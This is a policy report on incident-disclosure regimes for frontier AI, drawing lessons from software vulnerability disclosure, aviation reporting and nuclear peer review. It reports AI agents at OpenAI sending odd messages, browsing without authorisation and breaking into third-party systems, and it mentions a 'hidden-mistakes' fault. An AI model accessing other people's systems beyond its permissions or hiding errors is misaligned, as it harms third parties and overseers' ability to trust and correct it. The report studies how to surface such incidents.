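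If all three laws had clearly applied and the deadlines had run from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. It made a public statement on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. The laws would have made more difference to what followed, because the Code also calls for updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident. None of the laws would have required a report in late May, when one team had seen a warning sign but no harm had occurred.

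### Do reports reach anyone else?

A report to one authority may not reach anyone else. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require it to warn other developers or foreign governments. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes the names. The summary may help people who study trends, but it would come too late to warn a laboratory that is already running the same kind of test.

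According to Fortune, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. The Commission may therefore have known about the episode before the public did. Nobody has said whether the Commission warned other developers, or governments outside the EU.

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July did more to spread the news than any known report to a regulator. In it, the company told customers to change their access keys and told other companies what kind of attack to expect. The company also reported that when it tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use an open model on its own machines instead. Hugging Face told the providers about the problem, and OpenAI later gave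 Hugging Face special access to OpenAI's models for defensive work.

### What OpenAI and its critics want changed

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Such rules could cover a powerful model that a company never releases, which would close the gap in the EU's approach, but they would not by themselves settle which events a company must report.

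Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, wants frontier laboratories to release more data whenever their agents "interact with or affect third-party systems". This is closer to a usable trigger, because a legal duty along these lines would have covered the Hugging Face, German wiki and RubyGems incidents without anyone having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Agents routinely browse other people's websites, so a workable version would probably have to cover only unauthorised access. It would still not cover what OpenAI's team saw in May or the hidden-mistakes fault, because neither needs to involve anyone else's computer.

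Some members of Congress don't want to rely on the companies' own accounts. After the break-in, Casar and Representative Pat Ryan asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI further questions on 9 September, one of which cites an OpenAI employee who spoke to Time magazine about related incidents inside the company. Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require independent audits. A duty to report covers only incidents the company has noticed, but an auditor could look for ones it has missed, as outside researchers did in the RubyGems case.

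No federal system has filled the gap, and the incident rules of the companies' planned standards authority would bind only the companies that join.

### Employees who know of a danger

Some OpenAI employees saw the agents misbehave in May, but no regulator knew about it. Employees in that position may want to tell someone outside the company if they think it is ignoring a danger.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal, and that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a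 suitable independent organisation. If no adequate process existed, they wanted employees to be free to go public without revealing trade secrets unnecessarily.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or the company's own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

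These protections are narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the agents' messages by chance might not qualify. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the law's standard, and in late May the evidence was a few odd messages and some unauthorised browsing. Few people would risk their career by claiming that this could kill or injure more than 50 people. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee of laboratory A who calls laboratory B, or one who warns a foreign government.

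Some concerns reach the public anyway. The OpenAI employee quoted in the letter from Senator Blumenthal's office told Time that the break-in felt like "a big warning shot" from outside, but that there had been related incidents inside the company.

A company could keep its strongest models for internal use only. That could protect the public from misuse, but more of the most dangerous models would then fall outside the EU's reporting rules, and the independent researchers who test public models could not test them. Employees would be among the few people able to warn of a danger.

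## How well has shared disclosure worked in computer security?

Competitors, governments and outsiders in computer security have long told one another about dangerous flaws. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It slowed or stopped perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet, and the people fighting it had no agreed place to exchange what they learned. After a meeting to review the incident, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, formed a team to provide one, according to APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*. The team, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), is based at Carnegie Mellon University.

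In its early years CERT/CC reported each flaw to the vendor (the company whose product had the flaw) and generally told the public only once a fix existed. Vendors could therefore take as long as they liked. Researchers who lost patience turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing everything at once, often with working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that publicity forced vendors to act and let users protect themselves in the meantime, while vendors replied that it gave criminals the means to attack.

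CERT/CC set a deadline as a compromise. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed.

### From a report to a public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that strangers can read patients' records through a hospital booking program, and the vendor ignores her emails. On 1 March she reports the flaw to CERT/CC, which decides whether it is serious enough to take on and whether it can help. If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the vendor the same day and plans to publish on 15 April. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch and warn other companies whose products contain the same code. The flaw also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so everyone can refer to it by the same name. On 15 April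 CERT/CC publishes a note that describes the flaw and credits the researcher. If the vendor disputes the assessment, CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's statement.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication than usual when there is evidence of attacks, and later publication when a flaw requires a change to a technical standard. Before publication, CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution about the flaw, and sometimes also tells at-risk operators of critical infrastructure.

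Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, is stricter about who hears early. It normally refuses to send its reports to third parties, even affected ones, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches (Project Zero, 2019). It used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then users up to 30 more to install the patch. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) ended the extra 30 days in November, because attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Three days later, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) announced even shorter limits for flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software.

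| Who sets the limit | Days from report to publication in December 2026 | Planned change | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | None announced | Sooner, case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 | 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 | From January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

Both companies say the main reason for the change is that a long embargo is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw, and when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Vendors told Project Zero that if it cut the limit all at once, they might rush to fix the flaws with deadlines while worse ones waited, or stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. Project Zero is therefore shortening the limit in steps.

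### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

For over a decade before it adopted deadlines, Google's team let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Project Zero recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under a 90-day deadline, vendors fixed most flaws in time. Google (2015) reported that 85% of the first 154 fixed flaws had met the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws in Project Zero's count from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

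The average time to a fix also fell, from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021 (Schoen, 2022). Deadlines may have caused this drop, but the figures have no comparison group. Vendors may have become faster because they hired more security staff or because Project Zero's researchers had moved on to easier targets. Schoen also warned that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports unusually quickly because they trust them and know that the team will publish. If vendors delayed fixing other flaws to handle these reports, the faster fixes helped the average user less than they appear to.

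*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) came closer to comparing secret and published flaws. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to see how publication affected the speed of patching. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch on any given day, so a 1% chance while the flaw was secret would become about 2.4% once it was public. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC had handled the flaw, perhaps because they had better communication with CERT/CC or valued its analysis.

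The size and even the direction of such an effect depend on how the analyst adjusts for differences between flaws. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-examined data that Arora's team had released for 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws took longer to patch than private ones, possibly because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. In the blog's adjusted analysis, which accounted for severity, year and type of vendor, private flaws took about 35% longer to patch than public ones.

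That conclusion is shaky. The blog interprets a positive coefficient as a longer wait for a patch, but in this kind of statistical model it normally means a shorter one. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficient also changes sign in 2003. The model explains only about 15% of the variation, so the reanalysis is better evidence that the data are hard to interpret than that disclosure works.

A proper test would assign deadlines to flaws at random, and nobody seems to have done this. All these studies also measure how fast vendors write patches, which is only a step towards preventing harm. They cannot measure how many attacks the deadlines prevented or how many publication made possible. Project Zero has argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little, since turning a report into a reliable attack takes skill and money. AI has weakened this argument by reducing the skill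 and money required. It has also made it more dangerous to keep a flaw secret, because attackers are more likely to find it themselves.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The flaws discussed so far each involved one vendor. In 2017 Project Zero and several other research teams found flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its short-term memory, and a malicious program can use them to work out secrets such as passwords. Researchers named two versions of this attack Spectre and Meltdown.

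Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors on 1 June 2017. Its normal deadline would have expired at the end of August, but chip makers, operating system developers and large cloud companies all had to prepare changes that worked together, so Project Zero waited 216 days. It rarely makes such exceptions, and had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines by July 2025. In the meantime, other teams found the same flaws independently, so the secret was less safe than the seven-month embargo implied.

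The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux is developed in public, and outsiders noticed its programmers hurrying through an unusually large change to how it protects memory. The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel's chips had a serious flaw, and the companies published the next day.

Many affected organisations learned of the flaws only then, including smaller cloud companies, the developers of the OpenBSD operating system, and the US government's computer emergency team. Intel had already told some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. CERT/CC had also not been told in advance, and its first public note advised people to replace their processors. It soon advised them to install updates instead. Intel later had to withdraw some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

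The embargo gave the largest cloud companies and operating system developers time to get most of their defences ready, and no one has shown that attackers used either flaw before January 2018. But the companies that knew about the flaws chose whom else to tell, and they favoured their biggest customers and partners. The organisations they left out could start work only after the flaws were public and attackers could read about them. For AI, the equivalent would be three large American laboratories preparing for months while a smaller developer, unaware of the problem, kept training a model with the same fault.

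### Log4Shell

Log4j is free software that many Java programs use to record what they do. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company, reported that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. In the game Minecraft, typing the line into the chat box was enough. The volunteers who maintain Log4j for the Apache Software Foundation prepared a fix, but instructions for the attack were public by 9 December. The internet company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks as early as 1 December. The first fix was incomplete, so Apache issued more in the following weeks.

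Developers fixed the Log4j flaw quickly, but distributing the fix was hard. Thousands of products contained Log4j, often inside some other component, and many companies did not know they were using it. In 2022, a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Nobody could have privately warned every affected company, because nobody had a list of them and the warning would not have stayed secret among thousands of companies.

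Willis (2025) calls part of this delay the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier finishing a fix and the companies that use its component adding that fix to their own products. To shorten the gap, Project Zero began announcing that it had found a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the supplier. The announcements name the supplier, the product and the deadline but give no technical details. They let companies that depend on the product know that a fix is coming.

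The results are hard to judge because there is little information about the last step, getting fixes onto users' devices. By early November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 flaws that had been reported and fixed that year, 54 of them within 90 days. It gave dates for only 11 of the 57 showing when the first user's device was known to be protected. Another six flaws were overdue and unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

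Open development creates a further gap, like the one that exposed Meltdown, because programmers often publish a fix in the source code before users receive the finished update. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, Schoen found that the public fix took an average of 12 days and the update another 61. During those 61 days, an attacker could learn about the flaw from the code before users could install the fix.

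### Governments that want the flaw first

A government can use an unfixed flaw to spy on or attack its rivals, so it has a reason to learn of flaws early and keep some secret. Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also bar researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's vendor. That December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba's cloud company from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Alibaba had told Apache about the Log4Shell flaw but had not promptly told the ministry.

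In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Their evidence, mostly from public Chinese documents, shows who has access to the reports, but not that spies used a particular one in an attack. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules probably explained a rise in attacks by Chinese groups using previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, but those groups also had other ways to learn about such flaws.

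US agencies find and buy software flaws themselves, although the United States does not make vendors report all their flaws to the government within two days. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence and military use. They weigh the flaw's value to the government against how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. The rules favour disclosure but allow exceptions, including for flaws that agencies obtained under nondisclosure agreements. The government has said it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept.

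Keeping a software flaw secret can be harmful. The National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, reportedly more than five, before someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The US government blamed North Korea. Many victims had not installed the patch, and an earlier warning from the agency would have given them more time to do so.

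These cases matter for AI because some findings would be just as useful to a government. A developer would want to know about a way of getting hacking skills out of its widely used model, but an intelligence service could also use that method. Companies will report less to a shared system if they suspect that it passes such findings to spies. The hidden-mistakes fault carries less of this risk, although a government might still like to know that a rival country's models are unreliable.

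### More reports than repairs

The disclosure system also depends on the CVE catalogue. Without it, a hospital might not be able to tell whether two warnings described the same flaw. The catalogue serves an international system, but its main source of money is a US government contract, so it is exposed to one country's budget decisions. In April 2025 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, warned that the contract would expire the next day. The government extended it at the last moment, for eleven months.

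In 2026 the number of reports strained shared disclosure. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, has produced far more. By October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counted over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them.

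A month later, the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, only 217 of them marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. When Anthropic offered maintainers a service that sends them findings directly, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

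Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 flaws makes the backlog look worse than it is, because most of the 37,966 were candidates that nobody had checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them, and that the ledger marked 5,087 as disclosed. The fixes therefore covered about 4% of the disclosed flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that confirmed patches had reached 629 by the end of November, still only about 12% of the 5,087.

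Finding flaws now takes little effort, but checking them, writing patches and installing them still take people's time. Deadlines do not increase the number of volunteers who maintain free software. Anthropic has itself let deadlines slip. In November it admitted that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers and safer for users, but if vendors come to expect extensions, they have less reason to hurry. Alongside its new limits, Anthropic suggests patches where possible and agrees a pace with projects that would receive many reports. These measures address the shortage of labour more directly than deadlines do.

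AI safety reports could pile up in the same way if models start writing them. A laboratory that receives a thousand automated warnings about possible misalignment would have to check each one before acting on it.

### What carries over to AI safety findings

In some respects AI is an easier case than ordinary software. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a warning about a training method can reach most of those who need it in a few messages. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also apply a fix without waiting for users to install it. Models that people have downloaded are more like Log4j, because other developers build products on them and may keep using a faulty version for years.

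Reports of flaws are harder to confirm in AI than in other software. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note that users often cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, and cannot reproduce a fault once the developer has changed the model. A developer can also reject a valid report by saying that the model's error rate is within normal limits, because outsiders lack the data to check. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers state in advance what a model is for and that an independent panel settle disputes. AI also lacks an agreed list of flaw types, but this is probably temporary, since software lacked one for years after the CVE catalogue began in 1999.

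The lack of a patch is a more serious problem, and Spectre is the closest precedent. Spectre came from the way processors work, so vendors could only reduce the danger, often by making computers slower, and researchers kept finding new variants. A long embargo still made sense because publishing earlier would have helped attackers before defenders were ready. The hidden-mistakes fault also has no known cure, but it would be of little use to criminals, so the main reason for an embargo is weak.

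CERT/CC's rule shows that a deadline need not depend on a patch. For a misalignment finding, a deadline could give rivals time to test their models, stop using the faulty training step and warn customers. Nobody knows whether a deadline would make them act faster. The studies of Project Zero and CERT/CC measured how quickly vendors wrote patches, and a company may be less willing to pause a training run than to correct a line of code.

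Software deadlines also work because an outsider can enforce them. The researcher in the hospital example can publish on 15 April even if the vendor objects. No outsider knows about the hidden-mistakes fault, so no outsider can publish it. Bug bounties and public testing give outsiders some leverage over jailbreaks but little over faults in training. For findings of this kind, someone with access to the laboratory, such as an embedded evaluator or an employee with legal protection, would have to start the countdown to disclosure.

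## How well has it worked in aviation and nuclear power?

Airlines and nuclear power companies also learn of dangers that outsiders cannot see. Both industries now share warnings routinely, but they started only after disasters in which someone had known of the danger and the warning never reached the people who needed it.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The controller told the pilots that they were "cleared for the approach", and they took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet. The captain saw on his chart that the minimum safe altitude there was 3,400 feet, but decided that this did not apply to his route. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

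Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place. According to *Early Warning*, a study of confidential reporting systems, they were flying in good weather, saw the mountain and realised their error. They told United, which warned its own pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines because there was no system for passing on the details.

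The nuclear industry had a similar failure. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries its heat away. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes how a valve opened to relieve pressure and stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor was running at low power, it suffered no serious damage.

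Babcock & Wilcox had designed that reactor and a similar one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In early 1978 one of its senior engineers warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions for such an event, but the company sent none to its customers. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, warned of the same danger, but the NRC didn't tell the plants either. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators cut back the emergency water and took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The NRC memo *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, written later that year, discusses newspaper reports that the company's analyses might have prevented the accident or made it much less serious if the operators had received them in time.

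United's warning at least reached everyone at United, but the one at Babcock & Wilcox got lost between departments. Much the same happened to the sighting of the agents' messages inside OpenAI in May 2026. Companies cannot use a shared channel to pass on a warning that never reaches the employees who use that channel.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In May 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, invited pilots and controllers to report dangerous incidents. It promised not to use the reports against them and to waive some penalties. Many people were still wary because they would be confessing errors to the agency that could punish them, as Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over, since NASA did aviation research but had no power to discipline anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting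 System (ASRS), which Reynard later directed, opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

Suppose a pilot misunderstands a clearance and starts descending too early, but the controller notices in time. The pilot sends NASA a report online or by post. If it described a crime or an accident, NASA would have to forward it to the authorities with her name attached. This report describes neither, so two analysts with long experience in aviation read it within five working days, and one may telephone her for more detail. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the analysts then remove anything that could identify her and send back the strip of the form with her name on it as proof that she reported. NASA then destroys the original report.

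If the report points to a continuing hazard, the analysts send an alert with the names removed to whoever can correct it, such as the FAA or an airport. They also add selected reports to a public database and print extracts in a monthly newsletter, so pilots at every airline can learn from the mistake, a chance the TWA crew did not have.

The FAA may still hear of the pilot's mistake from the controller. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

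- She did not break the rule deliberately.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She reported within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The FAA also may not use her report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against her. Reynard thought that a reporting system might succeed without the waiver of penalties, but not without this protection. In 1979 the FAA narrowed the waiver. Reynard believed that the original version was too generous to last and would eventually have ended the whole program.

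If an AI company warned its rivals about a safety problem, it would need broader protection than a regulator's promise to limit its own enforcement, because an injured user could still cite the warning in a lawsuit. Destroying the recipient's copy would not help much, since the company would still have its own records.

### What two million reports can and cannot show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total, and NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Such a system can therefore handle many minor reports if it has enough experts to sort them, which partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's fear that too many reports would overwhelm regulators. Reynard added that his staff could not say which reports were trivial, because a report that seems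 unimportant alone may reveal a serious problem when read with others.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, and its analysts may not check a report by questioning other people, so recipients have to investigate for themselves. In 2023 an alert about confusing markings led Los Angeles airport to repaint a warning cross larger and closer to the runway. An alert about another airport turned out to concern a controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions. Billings, a NASA researcher, counted 130 alerts from the system's first three months, of which 108 had received replies and 70 had led to some action.

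These examples show that reports lead to repairs, but not how many accidents the repairs prevented. NASA calls that number "unknowable". Reynard thought it reasonable to believe the system had saved lives, but admitted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen.

The number of reports doesn't show how well a reporting system works, because it depends on how willing people are to report. Suppose 1,000 crews a year descend too early and 10% of them report it, which gives 100 reports. If the number of such descents halves but 30% of crews now report them, the system receives 150 reports and the problem seems to have grown. Reports to ASRS fell by 39% in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't show that each flight had become safer. Similarly, a laboratory that reports more AI incidents than its rivals may be looking harder for them.

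Since 2007, American airlines have pooled data from flight recorders, which capture every flight whether or not the pilot reports anything. Analysts can therefore calculate how often a dangerous event happens. A third party, MITRE, holds the data and removes the airlines' names. A joint government and industry team also set out in 1998 to make flying in the United States safer, and the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% over the next decade.

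It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from sharing, because airlines also bought safer aircraft and the FAA tightened its rules. The pilots' association AOPA credits two other changes that followed the TWA crash: clearer communication between pilots and controllers, and equipment that warns a crew when it is flying towards the ground. The warning equipment addresses the TWA accident more directly than a newsletter could.

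Even good data can go unused. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had passed dangerously close to each other there 85 times in a little over three years. The FAA had access to the data before the collision but had not acted on the pattern.

### Nuclear companies that grade one another

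Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked at the time of the report, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant, watching how people worked and checking the equipment. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. It gave its full assessment only to the company's chief executive and the plant's managers, but it told the NRC about serious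 problems.

INPO also graded each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant closing the plant, though INPO had given none since the late 1980s. Executives of weak plants faced pressure from the few people in the country who could fully understand their excuses. Those people also had a reason to help, and sometimes lent the weak plants their own staff.

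The companies' mutual insurer added financial pressure. It could see the grades and charged less to insure plants with good ones. It also required each company to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever tried the second option.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO could therefore force out executives, but only after more than two years and with the help of a regulator that had the legal power to close the plant.

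The companies probably accepted this more because they feared another accident would close the whole industry than because they would have to help pay for it. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, argues that after Three Mile Island they realised they were in effect one another's insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. But the most they could owe in 1979 was $5 million per reactor, compared with more than $150 million now.

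American nuclear plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. The oil spill commission credited INPO with part of the improvement, but the NRC was also regulating the plants throughout, and nobody can separate the two effects.

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the world's nuclear companies founded a similar organization, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. Its members include Russian, Chinese and American companies. Its teams visit plants in other countries, and their reports stay confidential. WANO has less power than INPO because it has to work with many governments, regulators and insurers.

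### When confidentiality protects a poor operator

People speak more freely to inspectors if they don't expect their words to be published. But local residents, investors and independent scientists can't press a plant to fix a problem they know nothing about. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that monitors nuclear safety, has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

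Davis-Besse became a test case in March 2002, when workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called this the most serious safety issue at an American plant since Three Mile Island. INPO had been inspecting Davis-Besse for two decades. In a confidential report to other companies, it blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that the same attitude might be common elsewhere. According to Schaefer's *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (2002), the public heard of this only because somebody leaked the report to the New York Times.

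The leak supports the critics, since people who lived near other plants had good reason to want that warning, but it is less clear that openness would have prevented the damage. The NRC publishes its own ratings of plants, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) cited Davis-Besse as that system's worst failure. The NRC had also let the plant put off an inspection that would have found the hole sooner. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that a task force blamed the owner, the NRC and the industry for failing to follow up relevant experience, including two cases of such corrosion in 1987. Unlike in 1977, when the lesson of Davis-Besse had not reached other plants, the relevant lessons were available to Davis-Besse by 2002, but neither its owner nor the NRC acted on them in time.

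At Fukushima in Japan, the most important warning came from inside TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, more than twice the height the company had prepared for. It gave this result to Japan's nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

WANO's reviews at that time mainly covered how people ran a plant, not whether its design could survive a flood. The reviews were confidential, so outsiders could not see what they had left out. WANO has since added emergency planning and some design issues to its reviews, and it visits plants more often. A stronger regulator might have demanded TEPCO's calculation earlier. *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Čavoški, 2013) counts the Japanese regulator's lack of independence among the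 main failings the accident exposed.

Fukushima is therefore a stronger argument against letting a company withhold its own findings than against confidential inspections. If TEPCO had published its estimate in 2008, scientists could have debated it and residents could have demanded a higher wall. Instead, it asked for further studies and told the regulator almost three years later. AI companies that find a possible fault also have to choose between disclosing it and studying it further first.

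### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening. By then the cloud had spread across much of Europe, and governments had lost two days when they could have warned people about contaminated food.

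Five months later, governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The IAEA is the UN-linked body that promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which now has 136 parties, including several international organisations, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

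A state must act when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must promptly add what it knows about the cause, the amount and kind of material, the weather and its own protective measures, and keep this information up to date. It may give details in confidence. The IAEA passes the notice on to its members, and every party must have a contact who can answer at any hour.

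The convention leaves states a lot of discretion. The country where the accident happens judges whether the radioactive release could matter to other countries. Reporting other accidents, such as one with a nuclear weapon, is voluntary. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and a state can opt out of having an arbitrator or the International Court of Justice settle disputes.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally in the air. No government had reported an accident. *2017*, a page by the European nuclear regulators' group ENSREG, explains how several countries worked backwards from weather data to estimate the material's source and how much had escaped. The results pointed to Russia, which denied any accident. The amounts were too small to harm people in other countries, so even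 a government that knew the source could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

In 2022 the National Commission for Radiation Protection of Ukraine accused Russia of breaching the convention when Russian forces attacked and occupied nuclear sites during the invasion. Countries have made better use of the convention's routine parts. Japan contacted the IAEA on the day the Fukushima accident began, and the officials countries name as contacts meet regularly in Vienna to improve their arrangements.

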